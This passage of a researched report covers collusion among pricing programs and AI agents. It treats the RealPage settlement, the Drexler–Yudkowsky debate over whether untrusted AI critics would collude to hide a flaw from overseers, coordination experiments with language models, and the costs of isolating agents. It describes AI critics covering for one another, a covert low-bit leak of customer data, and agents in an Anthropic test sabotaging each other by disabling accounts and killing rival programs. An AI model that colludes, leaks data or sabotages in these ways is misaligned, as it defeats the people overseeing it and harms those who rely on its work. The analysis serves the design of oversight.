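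Another approach changes what the sellers learn. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations by Chica and co-authors (2024) in which Q-learning programs received a penalty whenever they charged more than the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty increased, and almost disappeared when the penalty was large. If every seller charges the same high price, none is above the average, so the penalty probably works by discouraging any seller from raising its price first. This approach requires access to every seller's learning process, which a regulator or marketplace rarely has.

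*Institutional AI* (2026) tested rules for language models in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total production rises. Firms can collude by producing less. In one version, the agents' instructions included a written ban on collusion. In another, a separate program looked for evidence of coordination and applied penalties from a published set of rules, which also let offenders regain good standing. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with neither measure and in 5.6% with the enforced rules. The written ban alone brought no reliable improvement.

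This was a large effect, but it came from monitoring and sanctions, since the agents could still see the market.

### RealPage's shared store of private data

A pricing program can also connect competitors who never communicate, if they all give it their data. In 2024, the US government and several states sued RealPage, the largest US provider of commercial software for setting apartment rents. They alleged that landlords who should have been competing had agreed, by using its software, to share private information and align their rents.

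Suppose landlord A gives a new tenant one month free. People browsing the listings see only the asking rent, but A's property management software records what the tenant pays. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that supports stronger competition enforcement, notes that RealPage updated such data every night. RealPage's software could then use it when recommending a rent to landlord B across the street.

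Landlord A's actions change a shared store of data that affects the price landlord B receives, even though B never sees A's records and A never sends B a message. The store therefore works as shared memory that RealPage's software reads for both landlords. It can also reveal secret discounts that a landlord might use to undercut the others.

According to the Department of Justice, RealPage's software used current private data to calculate rents ("runtime operation" in the settlement), and RealPage also used private data to train the models that predict how many people will apply for an apartment or renew a lease. Deleting the current data would therefore not have removed everything the models had learned.

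The government also objected to features that needed no further exchange of data. The software would not recommend a rent below a certain floor, but allowed recommendations above the matching ceiling. Another feature raised the recommended rent once a building had filled its target number of apartments. RealPage also held meetings at which competing landlords allegedly discussed pricing strategies, so they had a direct channel too.

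### What the settlement forbids and allows

RealPage and the government agreed to settle in November 2025. The table summarises the main terms of the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025).

| Channel or feature | What the terms forbid | What stays allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a rent | Using other owners' private data, with narrow exceptions | The owner's own data and public data |
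| Training models | Private data that is under 12 months old or from active leases | Older data from leases that have ended |
| Local patterns in private training data | Detail below state level in the three current models, or below national level in new ones | State or national patterns |
| Surveys of landlords | Collecting new private data to set rents | Public information, such as asking rents |
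| User meetings | Discussing pricing strategies, or market trends based on private data | Discussing how the software works |
| Recommended rents | Rewarding landlords for accepting them or making them hard to reject | Automatic acceptance within limits each landlord sets |

The limit on daily rent changes must also be the same for increases and decreases, at a percentage the landlord chooses. If the software can go above its price ceiling, it must let the landlord allow prices equally far below the floor.

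The age rule has two parts because a lease can last longer than 12 months. RealPage may train on a record only if it is at least 12 months old and the lease has ended. To avoid checking every lease, RealPage may treat all leases in a copy of its database as ended once the copy is 16 months old. For a model that goes into use on 1 December 2026, the copy must date from 1 August 2025 or earlier. An 18-month lease from July 2025 would count as ended while it was still running. The Department of Justice accepts this because only about 7% of leases last longer than a year.

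Even when other owners' rents are old, RealPage may use them only to train the model that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer, not to calculate a market rent. There is a narrow exception for new buildings.

The exception covers buildings with less than two years of their own history. If the owner has no comparable property, RealPage may use private data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. It may not use the same outside data for competing owners in one area, since that would again give them a common source. RealPage may also continue limited use of surveys from before 30 September 2024.

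Landlords may also be able to use competitors' data by entering it themselves. The proposed terms bar RealPage from training on what a landlord enters about a competitor's building, or sharing it with other owners, but do not clearly stop the software from using it to calculate that same landlord's rent. The American Antitrust Institute fears that a landlord in a concentrated market could collect its competitors' plans and enter them. The institute also says RealPage may train on such data, but the proposed terms forbid this.

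The institute also found an ambiguity in the central ban. The terms bar RealPage from using private data from any property other than a "Subject Property", meaning one that receives a price from the software. That term could mean only the building being priced at that moment, which would put every other owner's private data off limits, or all of RealPage's customers at once, which would still let the software pool their data. The institute thinks the stricter reading is probably right. The Department of Justice's explanation supports that reading, because it limits the calculation to public data and the owner's own private data. But a company has a reason to prefer the looser reading, so the institute wanted clearer wording.

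The settlement also gives an outside monitor access to RealPage's code, training records and staff for three years. The government can extend this period by up to 18 months. A compliance officer must attend the user meetings or send somebody trained in antitrust law. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

### The cases in late 2026

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). According to Fortune (2025), RealPage did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing, so no court has decided whether the government's account is correct.

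Other cases continued. North Carolina's attorney general confirmed to WSOC-TV that the state's case was still active. RealPage argued that the federal settlement had made the states' claims pointless, and Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states asked the court to reject that argument. The Department of Justice filed a proposed judgment for the landlord Willow Bridge in July 2026, and a later department filing gives September 4 as the date for the landlord Pinnacle's. In the District of Columbia's separate lawsuit, a judge cancelled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

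Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. Strupp (2026) reported in November, in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, that a federal court in Tennessee had approved settlements worth nearly $360 million.

### Are public prices enough to collude?

The American Antitrust Institute argues that the settlement may not lower rents even if RealPage obeys every term. RealPage can still train its models on recent, local data if the data is public. The property website Zillow, for example, publishes monthly figures on rents and available apartments, which RealPage can combine with its older private data.

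The institute is also concerned that many landlords will still follow the same pricing rules. In its example, RealPage recommends a 20% rent increase to every customer in a city. Each landlord expects the others to have received similar advice, so each feels safe raising rents by 10%, even though nobody has used private data. The settlement makes it easier to reject a recommendation, but the institute points out that a high recommendation may influence landlords who don't accept it in full.

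The example doesn't explain why a landlord with empty apartments would not undercut the others to fill them. Under the repeated-game condition, one possible reason is that rivals can see a lower asking rent and respond. Anthropic's experiment makes the concern more plausible. However, apartments differ and a landlord can only fill the ones it has, so undercutting wins fewer customers than in a Bertrand game, but a price war also does less damage.

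The Department of Justice bases the settlement on the principle that companies should not set prices using insight from their competitors' private data. It argues that each landlord will decide more independently if the software uses only that landlord's data and public information, and if the landlord sets its own limits. The department continued to support the terms in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026), which covers eight comments on the settlement.

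The settlement reasonably addresses the allegation of sharing private data, but it does less to address tacit collusion. US antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and a landlord that only reads public listings and follows them has not made one. Rents could therefore remain uncompetitive even after the settlement removes RealPage's shared data.

Removing private channels should make some price cuts harder to detect. A landlord can again offer a tenant a private discount or a cheaper renewal without RealPage's software using it to price a competitor's apartments. But advertised discounts remain public, as do the asking rents and discounts that a landlord gives anyone who seems to be a prospective renter. Hiding these too would make it harder for real renters to compare apartments.

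The restrictions may also make the software less useful. The institute cites a 2024 study by Calder-Wang and Kim, which found that when demand was weak, rents fell faster where more landlords used pricing software. Older and less local data could make the models slower to respond to weak demand. The institute suspects that RealPage accepted these limits because it can get around them with public data, but RealPage would also have wanted to avoid a trial.

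RealPage had 180 days, until late May 2026 at the earliest, to make most of the changes, so rents have had little time to respond. The institute wants the government to keep tracking rents in the affected cities. The government can reopen the case within five years of the judgment taking effect if it decides that the terms have not fully repaired the harm.

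## Using very capable AI systems without collusion: Drexler's proposal and its critics

A company that puts questions to several AI systems can control almost everything each of them sees, whereas a marketplace has to show its prices to buyers. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argues that such control could prevent collusion even among systems far more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn that AI could cause human extinction, thinks such systems would still find a way to cooperate, without exchanging messages.

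### Answers from systems that nobody trusts

Drexler's argument concerns "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. Suppose a company asks an oracle to write a program that controls a power grid, and the program is too complicated for people to check. The oracle could hide a flaw in it. The company could ask a second oracle to look for flaws, but a common objection is that the second would cover for the first. If that were always true, adding more oracles would never help, and people could not safely use very capable AI to work on AI safety until they knew how to make a single system trustworthy.

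Drexler disputes the claim that very capable AI systems will always collude. He claims that some arrangements of untrusted systems would prevent collusion, so one arrangement that fails does not refute him. This is a fairly weak claim, and a designer also needs to know which arrangements work and whether anyone can build them.

### The six conditions

The 2019 report lists five conditions that tend to disrupt collusion. Drexler added limited communication to the list in 2022, and his *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) repeats the expanded list.

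| Condition | How it should hinder collusion |
|---|---|
| Many systems | More of them have to go along with the deception |
| Sensitivity to defectors | One system that tells the truth spoils the plan |
| Diversity | Systems with different histories and opposing goals have less to agree on |
| Limited communication | Systems cannot negotiate or pass on new information |
| Single moves that others mostly cannot observe | Nobody can reward or punish an earlier choice |
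| Little shared knowledge | A system cannot tell who else is involved or what they know |

Adding systems makes a deception less likely to succeed only if defectors can make it fail. Suppose each system has a 50% chance of going along with a deception, independently of the others. If every system has to take part, the deception succeeds 25% of the time with two systems and about 0.1% of the time with ten (0.5¹⁰). But if any two are enough, the chance rises from 25% with two systems to 99% with ten. The company should therefore let any one critic block the program, as with the code reviewers in Section 7.

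Copies of one model would not decide independently, which is one reason to use different systems. Drexler suggests having several different systems propose competing answers and others criticise them. He does not list a reward for exposing other systems as a separate condition, but a critic whose objective is to find faults is already rewarded for exposing them.

Limited communication includes less obvious details. For example, systems without a shared clock would find it hard to act at the same moment.

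Using a fixed model that starts each question in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones, limits each interaction to a single move. In the repeated-game condition from Section 8, this amounts to setting the weight on future profit to zero, so no threat of retaliation can hold a cartel together. It would not stop the author and the reviewer from colluding, because they need no such threat.

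The designer limits shared knowledge by giving each system only the information its task requires. A critic that checks one part of the program doesn't need to know who wrote it or who else is checking. The designer can also restart a saved copy of a system many times, each time with no memory of earlier attempts and slightly different inputs, and look for inconsistent answers.

Drexler expects designers to want most of these features anyway, because competing proposals and independent criticism improve the answers. The 2025 version extends the idea from answering questions to carrying out large projects. AI systems propose competing plans, people choose between the plans with advice from other systems, specialised agents carry out the steps, and further systems monitor the work.

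### Cooperation without a message

Yudkowsky asks us to imagine 20 systems that are much more intelligent than their designers and would all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. The designers have set things up in a way that they expect will make the systems betray each other. The systems can work this out too, want a different result, and are better than the designers at finding ways to get it. Yudkowsky calls it hubris to expect them to fail. The systems would not need similar goals to cooperate, since two systems that want different futures could both prefer a 50% chance of getting their own way over being switched off by people.

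Suppose critics A and B both notice a hidden flaw in the power-grid program, and both would benefit if it went unfixed. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first.

| | B stays silent | B reports the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A reports the flaw** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, as in Section 8, so standard game theory predicts that both critics will report the flaw, as the designer wants.

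But if A and B are exact copies with the same input, they will make the same choice. They can end up with 3 points each or 1 point each, so silence is better. Conditional cooperation extends this reasoning to systems that are not copies but can predict each other. Let *q* be the probability that B's choice matches A's. A's expected payoffs are then

silence: 3*q*

reporting: *q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q*

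and silence is better if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. A and B don't have to communicate for this to work. Each only has to estimate how the other will reason.

The calculation treats A's own choice as evidence about B's, and decision theorists disagree about whether it should. According to causal decision theory, A should report the flaw however similar A and B are, because A cannot change what B does. Yudkowsky expects very capable systems to take the similarity into account.

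Drexler's conditions make silence less attractive in this model. If a lone reporter earned 20 points instead of 5, *q* would have to exceed 91% for silence to be the better choice. With the original payoffs but ten critics, any of whom could spoil the plan, the threshold would be about 89%, assuming that the other nine each match A's choice independently. Diversity and secrecy should also lower *q*. Much of the dispute is therefore about how well systems built to differ could predict each other. Yudkowsky thinks they could do so well enough to cooperate. Each would consider the range of minds the others might have and cooperate if enough of those minds would too. People could not join such a group because they cannot predict the systems that well. If they could, they could pick out a single trustworthy system and would not need the others to check it.

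Yudkowsky also doubts that designers can set the systems' payoffs to prevent collusion. Two systems with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but he thinks current training methods give far too little control over a system's goals to arrange this. An AI critic that looks for deception also has to learn to reason about other minds and how they deceive, which are the skills collusion requires. He would rather build one system that works on a single engineering problem and never thinks about minds.

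### Choosing the same plan

Two critics that want to cooperate may still have to choose among many possible plans. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* illustrates the problem with a game in which two players win a prize if they separately choose the same number from 1 to 100. Random choices would match 1% of the time. People do much better because they tend to choose numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100. If both players choose at random among those three, they match a third of the time.

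These numbers are focal points, Thomas Schelling's idea from Section 1. Focal points depend on what the players have in common. If one player sees the list in a different order, "the first option" no longer refers to the same thing for both. A designer can make collusion harder by giving each system its own order and labels, although a number such as 50 would still stand out.

A focal point helps the critics find the same plan, and conditional cooperation gives each critic a reason to keep to that plan even when it would gain by betraying the others. If the critics can hide a flaw just by staying silent, they hardly need a focal point.

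### Drexler's reply

Drexler objects that Yudkowsky's argument assumes minds with lasting goals that can benefit from a deal. He prefers to talk about systems that perform tasks at a superintelligent level, which need not have goals beyond the task. He points out that developers first train language models to predict text. The resulting model can imitate a person with goals without having those goals itself. An oracle that answers one question, keeps no memory and gains nothing from a later takeover has no obvious reason to conceal another oracle's lie.

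Drexler also considers the worst case, in which every system has dangerous goals and can infer a great deal about the world from very little information. He argues that such systems would infer that some of the others are specialised critics and competitors unlike themselves, and would conclude that joining a deception was risky. This part of his reply is weaker, because systems that can infer so much might also infer which others would cooperate.

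Drexler says critics would need something close to a theorem to reject the whole approach. Yudkowsky accepts that there will be no formal proof and that some set of 20 superintelligences would betray each other. He also accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but he doubts they could do anything important enough to stop somebody else from building dangerous ones. Drexler answers that weaker systems could excel at limited tasks such as engineering design and simulated attacks, and that people could use them to build strong defences first.

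Drexler's description fits an oracle better than it fits the AI agents of 2026. The OpenAI incident in July counts against the expectation that designers will meet Drexler's conditions because they are useful anyway, since OpenAI wanted isolation and did not achieve it. The incident does not refute the proposal itself, because the agents had a message board and did not need every agent to take part.

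### Large ensembles and two-player games

David Dalrymple, who works on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, takes a position between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's. He finds Drexler's case convincing for large, carefully designed groups of systems. But he agrees with Yudkowsky that in an unconstrained two-player game, collusion probably becomes almost certain as the players become more capable.

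Dalrymple's example of a two-player game is AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges which is right. Debate gives each system a reason to expose the other's mistakes, but only these two need to cooperate to deceive the judge. They may be copies of one model, and each can read everything the other writes. The author and the reviewer are in a similar position, except that the company rewards them for agreeing.

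Dalrymple also favours giving AI systems tasks in which collusion could not corrupt the result. In a branch-and-bound search, for example, a program looks for the cheapest delivery route by discarding whole groups of routes. An AI system can suggest which groups to examine first and how to prove that none of their routes is cheap enough. Ordinary software discards a group only after checking the proof. Colluding AI systems could slow the search but could not make the software accept a wrong answer. This works only for problems whose answers software can check, which excludes many of the questions people most want to ask.

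### Thirty agents and one branch name

Anthropic has shown how alike the choices of separate agents can be. In one test, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work on the code, and give it any name. Eighteen of them chose "mvp-game-loop". If we picked two of the 30 agents at random, the probability that both had chosen this name would be

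(18 × 17) / (30 × 29) ≈ 35%.

In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program. The agents in this second case could talk to each other, so their similar choices are weaker evidence that agents can coordinate without contact.

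None of this was collusion, because the agents had nothing to gain from using the same branch name and nobody was harmed. Similarity gives agents a way to coordinate but not a motive, and it can also work against them. In another test, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. Without any other way to coordinate, they all began sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Similarity could still help agents that did have a motive to collude, because each could guess the others' plan by asking what it would do itself.

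Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different instructions and histories and will not all run on the same model.

### Language models in coordination games

Other researchers have asked models to coordinate on purpose. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* reuses 28 multiple-choice questions that economists had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. A score of 1 means that two players match as often as they would by choosing at random, and on a question with five options, a score of 5 means that everyone chose the same one.

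| Asked to coordinate | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

These scores compare models only within their own family. When the researchers pooled several families, people did clearly better than the models on the Nottingham questions. On one of these, people mostly chose Saturday night from a list of times, while the models split between two options. Telling the models to think like someone from Nottingham raised their score on that question to 4.74. Longer reasoning did not improve coordination, and one model often reasoned at length before choosing the first option in a shuffled list. The main results come from models released in 2024 and 2025.

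*For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) also found that isolated copies of one model coordinated better than models from different families. The mixed pairs still succeeded 40% to 83% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

A game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* shows how different models can interpret the same signal differently. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a lamp at no penalty, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, which guarantees the pair a total of 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the lamp to mean a cat, so two copies did well together. GPT-5.2 took the lamp to mean a dog. Each model's written reasoning described its own convention as the natural one.

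Some models did worse when they knew their partner was a copy. GPT-5.2, playing Alice, had paid to show the animal about 75% of the time, but did so only about 5% of the time when the researchers told it that Bob was an identical model. In the other cases, it switched on the lamp whichever animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the lamp. Newer models were not consistently better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2.

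*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* comes closer to testing conditional cooperation, because some of its games reward betrayal. The researchers told each model that its counterpart was the same model and that it should maximise its own reward. They scored the results so that 0 is the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium (mutual betrayal in the prisoner's dilemma) and 1 is the best joint outcome. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in a group of three games that included the prisoner's dilemma, or roughly half of the possible gain from cooperating. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven kinds of game.

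The models may have cooperated because they had learned from human writing that cooperation is the expected answer, rather than because they recognised a copy of themselves. Most of the small, openly available models also scored above zero in the prisoner's dilemma. All the models knew they were playing a copy, so the results don't show how much that knowledge contributed.

### How the six conditions hold up

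Diversity has the most consistent support, since models from different families coordinated less well in several kinds of game. It makes a match less likely, but still possible. Diversity may also become harder to achieve. As Section 7 described, more accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes, and developers might also give their models similar written principles.

Limiting communication works well against collusion when the colluders need information that only one of them has. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave two agents halves of one calculation. One could work out 34 and the other 39, and both had to report the product, 1,326. Each agent's instructions described a storage area as its own workspace, but the two agents shared that area with each other and with two more agents that had unrelated tasks.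 Nobody told the agents that others existed. The researchers built two separate versions of the experiment, and both agents found the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. When the researchers made each storage area private and changed nothing else, the agents succeeded in none of 50 runs in either version.

The agents were doing their assigned task, so this was not collusion. But it suggests that closing a channel can completely stop coordination that depends on new information.

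Narrowing a channel gives less protection if the colluders already know what to send. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, returns to Lampson's example of a program that leaks a customer's data through the amount of a bill. An ordinary program has no reason to choose the most damaging fact. Two capable agents might both recognise which fact that is, perhaps whether the customer has a certain illness, and then the bill only has to carry a yes or a no. If 1% of customers have the illness, the answer contains on average just

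−0.01 log₂(0.01) − 0.99 log₂(0.99) ≈ 0.08 bits.

Narrowing the channel would rule out this leak only if the designer got the channel's capacity below that figure. Otherwise, Schroeder de Witt argues, the designer has to show that the sender does not act strategically or that the two agents have no common way to recognise the damaging fact. The argument is theoretical, but the focal-point experiments make its assumption of a common starting point plausible.

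Evidence from *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* weakens the case for relying on single-move interactions to prevent collusion. The models played one round without any memory and still did better than mutual betrayal. Removing repetition prevents retaliation, but agents inclined to cooperate from the start can still do so.

Withholding knowledge of the other agents also offers limited protection. The agents that Abrahamsson and colleagues tested used each other's results without being told that other agents were present. Much depended on one sentence in their instructions, which asked them to check the workspace again before submitting. When the researchers removed it, one model went from reading other agents' entries in 50 of 50 runs to doing so in 1 of 50. A designer could easily include such a sentence without thinking about collusion. The lamp game, however, suggests that agents do not always benefit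 from knowing who their partner is.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* gives some support for using many systems. Coordination became much less reliable in games with four to six players. With three actions to choose from, most models did worse than the Nash equilibrium. But the researchers left the two frontier models, which had coordinated best in pairs, out of these games because of the cost.

None of these experiments tested how sensitive collusion is to defectors, or what happens when a critic gains by exposing the others. To test this, researchers could show several capable models a flaw that they would all benefit from hiding, reward any model that reported it, and vary the size of the reward and the number of models. The results would not show how systems much more capable than today's would behave, which is what Yudkowsky's objection is about.

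## What isolation costs: coordinated and independent agents compared

Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each agent a private storage area, which stopped the agents from coordinating but also from finishing their assigned calculation. Isolation reduces performance this much only when agents need information that other agents have. Several experiments from 2026 compare agents that can communicate with agents that cannot, and the difference in performance ranges from almost nothing to most of what the group could have achieved.

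### Searching for software flaws

In August 2026, Anthropic compared two ways of finding security vulnerabilities in open-source software. In the first, 45 agents searched 15 projects. Each had its own virtual machine and the same instructions, and all could post on a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were new and valid. In the second, independent agents each searched a section of code that Anthropic had assigned in advance. The table shows the results for the model Claude Mythos Preview.

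| | Agents with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per vulnerability | about 102,000 | about 310,000 |

The agents with a forum appear to be three times as efficient as the independent agents, but they could search anywhere, while the independent agents had to stay in each project's core directories. About half of the team's 266 vulnerabilities were outside those directories. Dividing the team's 27 million tokens by the other 133 or so gives about 203,000 tokens per vulnerability, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this basis. Chance could explain much of the remaining gap, because the independent agents found only 21 vulnerabilities. However, the forum may still have helped, because the 27 million tokens include those the team used outside the core directories.

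Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, and Anthropic describes the methods as largely complementary. However, the independent agents would have added only 9 vulnerabilities to the team's 266, while the team would have added 254 to the independent agents' 21.

The agents with a forum built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects this sort of coordination to outperform uncoordinated search in future. To measure what the forum itself contributed, researchers would have to let independent agents search the same projects without restrictions and with the same number of tokens. Until then, the experiment gives little reason to think that removing the forum would triple the price of each finding.

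### When one agent's progress helps the next

Isolation is a much bigger disadvantage when agents could otherwise build on each other's discoveries. Park, Kontonis and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) using ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games without instructions. Each game has 6 to 10 levels, and players have to carry what they learn from one level to the next. Teams of identical agents shared a folder with a message log and a record of results. Independent agents had the same tools and individual budgets, but no shared folder.

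Five-agent teams running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 8.0% of games, while the best of five independent agents completed 2.2%. It took 33 independent agents to match the team. A single agent failed one game in all 64 attempts, but five-agent teams completed it in 65% of 20 trials. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra do well on this benchmark, and the researchers chose a model that still had room to improve.

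A simple calculation shows why sharing helps in games with levels. Suppose a game has three levels and each agent has a 20% chance of working out any one of them. An agent working alone completes the game with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. The chance that at least one of five independent agents succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.008)⁵ ≈ 3.9%.

If the five share every solution, they pass a level whenever any one of them works it out, so their chance is

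(1 − 0.8⁵)³ ≈ 30%.

In a game with only one level, both groups would have the same chance, about 67%. Sharing therefore adds little to a search whose steps do not depend on each other, such as looking for separate flaws in separate files.

Communication also uses tokens. The five-agent teams used nearly twice as many as five independent agents. Matching their performance would have taken 33 independent agents, which would have used about 4.9 times as many tokens as the team. Independent agents did better when each had fewer than about 400,000 output tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks in which agents often cannot tell which partial solution is better, two communicating agents did no better than two separate attempts.

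The largest benefits may also require a wide channel. In another experiment, Park and colleagues had agents make the smallest program they could for recognising handwritten digits. Four communicating agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol reached 1,957 bytes by improving and combining each other's programs, while the best independent agent reached 3,160. A program of 1,957 bytes can carry up to 15,656 bits, compared with one bit for an approve-or-reject verdict. The designer could let the agents share only their scores, but then they could not build on each other's programs.

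### Facts scattered among several agents

Dividing information between agents can lead them to make worse decisions, even if they are free to discuss it. Anthropic tested this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts that all the agents know point to the wrong choice.

Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates, Adams and Baker. All four know the same two points in Adams's favour, and each also knows a different point in Baker's favour. Each agent sees Adams ahead by two points to one, so if they vote without talking, all four choose Adams. Yet together they know four points in Baker's favour and only two in Adams's.

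Anthropic tested groups of four agents that could talk before they voted. In 400 cases per model, groups running on Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. Voting by coin toss would have given it a majority 31% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. As in similar experiments with people, the discussions tended to settle on what everybody already knew.

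This is a serious drawback of rules such as the Chinese Wall, which deliberately separate facts between agents. Even if the agents can communicate later, they may not mention the fact that matters, or the others may give it too little weight.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to keep the facts together. Let *E* be all the evidence and *M* a message that an agent writes from it. If *I* measures how much information one thing gives about another, then

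*I*(answer; *M*) ≤ *I*(answer; *E*).

A message between agents can leave out evidence but cannot add to it, so a single agent that makes perfect use of the evidence has an advantage over a team with the same reasoning budget. In one study, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require linking several facts when both used the same number of thinking tokens. The researchers argue that teams become competitive when a single agent handles a large amount of material poorly or when the team uses more computation.

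A single agent also has no partner to collude with, so the company should consider whether a task needs several agents before deciding how to isolate them. It would still want an independent check on the result.

### Agents that share a resource but cannot talk

Isolation can go wrong if the designer stops agents from messaging each other but leaves them competing for the same resource. The agents described in Section 9 that flooded a job queue were in this position. Anthropic suggests a central forum where such agents could agree on rules.

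To keep the agents apart, a designer could instead give each a fixed quota of jobs. This would also stop an agent from signalling to the others by keeping the queue busy, but quotas can go unused, like the idle time slots in seL4.

In another Anthropic experiment, three agents worked on the same server to translate the same program into three different programming languages. At first, none of them knew about the others. With every model, the agents soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other's work, for example by disabling accounts and repeatedly shutting down rival programs.

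Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end. In many of the successful runs, agents explained themselves in text files or in the notes attached to code changes. OpenAI's agents had improvised storage channels in a similar way, but Anthropic's agents used theirs to end a conflict and ask for a person's help. Giving each agent its own copy of the program would have prevented the conflict without the need for a channel.

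### Five layouts on six kinds of task

The most systematic comparison of team layouts, according to Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, is a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It first appeared in December 2025 and has since grown from 180 to 260 configurations, as *PACE* (2026) notes. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all now old, and compared five layouts:

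- a single agent
- independent agents, whose results are combined only at the end
- a centralised team, in which a coordinator exchanges messages with each of the others
- a decentralised team, in which all the agents debate with one another
- a hybrid team, which has a coordinator and some direct links between the other agents.

The table shows average success rates on five of the six benchmarks. The last column gives the highest rate among the three layouts that allow communication.

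| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Best communicating team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing company finances | 35% | 55% | 63% (centralised) |
| Using office software | 63% | 56% | 66% (decentralised) |
| Researching questions on the web | 32% | 21% | 35% (decentralised) |
| Fixing reported software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% (hybrid) |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 35% (hybrid) |

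Independent agents scored 7 to 18 percentage points below the best communicating team. This gap slightly overstates the loss from isolation because it compares one layout with the best of three. On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, independent agents scored 35% and centralised teams 28%, so communication does not always help.

Financial analysis suits a team because separate agents can study revenue, costs and competitors, then combine their results. In Minecraft, each crafting step changes the materials available for the next. Splitting the work hurt every kind of team there, and the isolated agents did worst. The study kept the total budget roughly equal, so each member of a team also had less capacity to reason than a single agent.

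The study reports "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams, relative to a single agent. In the latest version, these figures come from analysing the text of the agents' runs and are not ratios of task failure rates. Averaged over the finance, office, web and Minecraft tasks, independent agents failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. The amplification measure also did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other differences between the layouts.

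The researchers later tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, on web research. Independent agents scored 35% to 40%, and the best communicating teams scored 48% to 50%. The gap of 10 to 13 points suggests that isolation still lowered scores as models improved, though these models are also no longer the latest.

The study's best-known result is a rule of thumb that adding communicating agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. If so, isolation should hurt performance less as models improve, because agents would gain less from communicating. The evidence is weaker than the precise figure suggests. Yang and Shi point out that the underlying statistical effect does not survive a stricter test, and that the study offers the figure as a practical guide. *PACE* adds that gains for weaker agents may come from extra computing rather than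 communication.

### Separating the planner from the tools

Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They divided the work among three agents in a way that resembled a separation of duties. One agent planned and talked to the customer, only the second could read or change the company's records, and the third advised on company policy. They used fairly small models from OpenAI, Google and the Qwen family.

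The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid combinations of model and business, and tied in the other. Across the 12 combinations in the main analysis, the share of tasks it solved was 28 percentage points lower on average. In the two cases where the rule clearly predicted a benefit, the team did worse by 13 and 22 points. With no limit on tokens, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times the typical number of tokens.

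Much of the trouble arose because the planner never saw the descriptions of the second agent's tools, so only about a quarter of its orders to change a record went through exactly as written. Some orders named a tool that did not exist, and others used the wrong labels for the data. In a small test, Yang and Shi gave the planner the descriptions but not the ability to use the tools, and 13 of 18 orders then went through as written.

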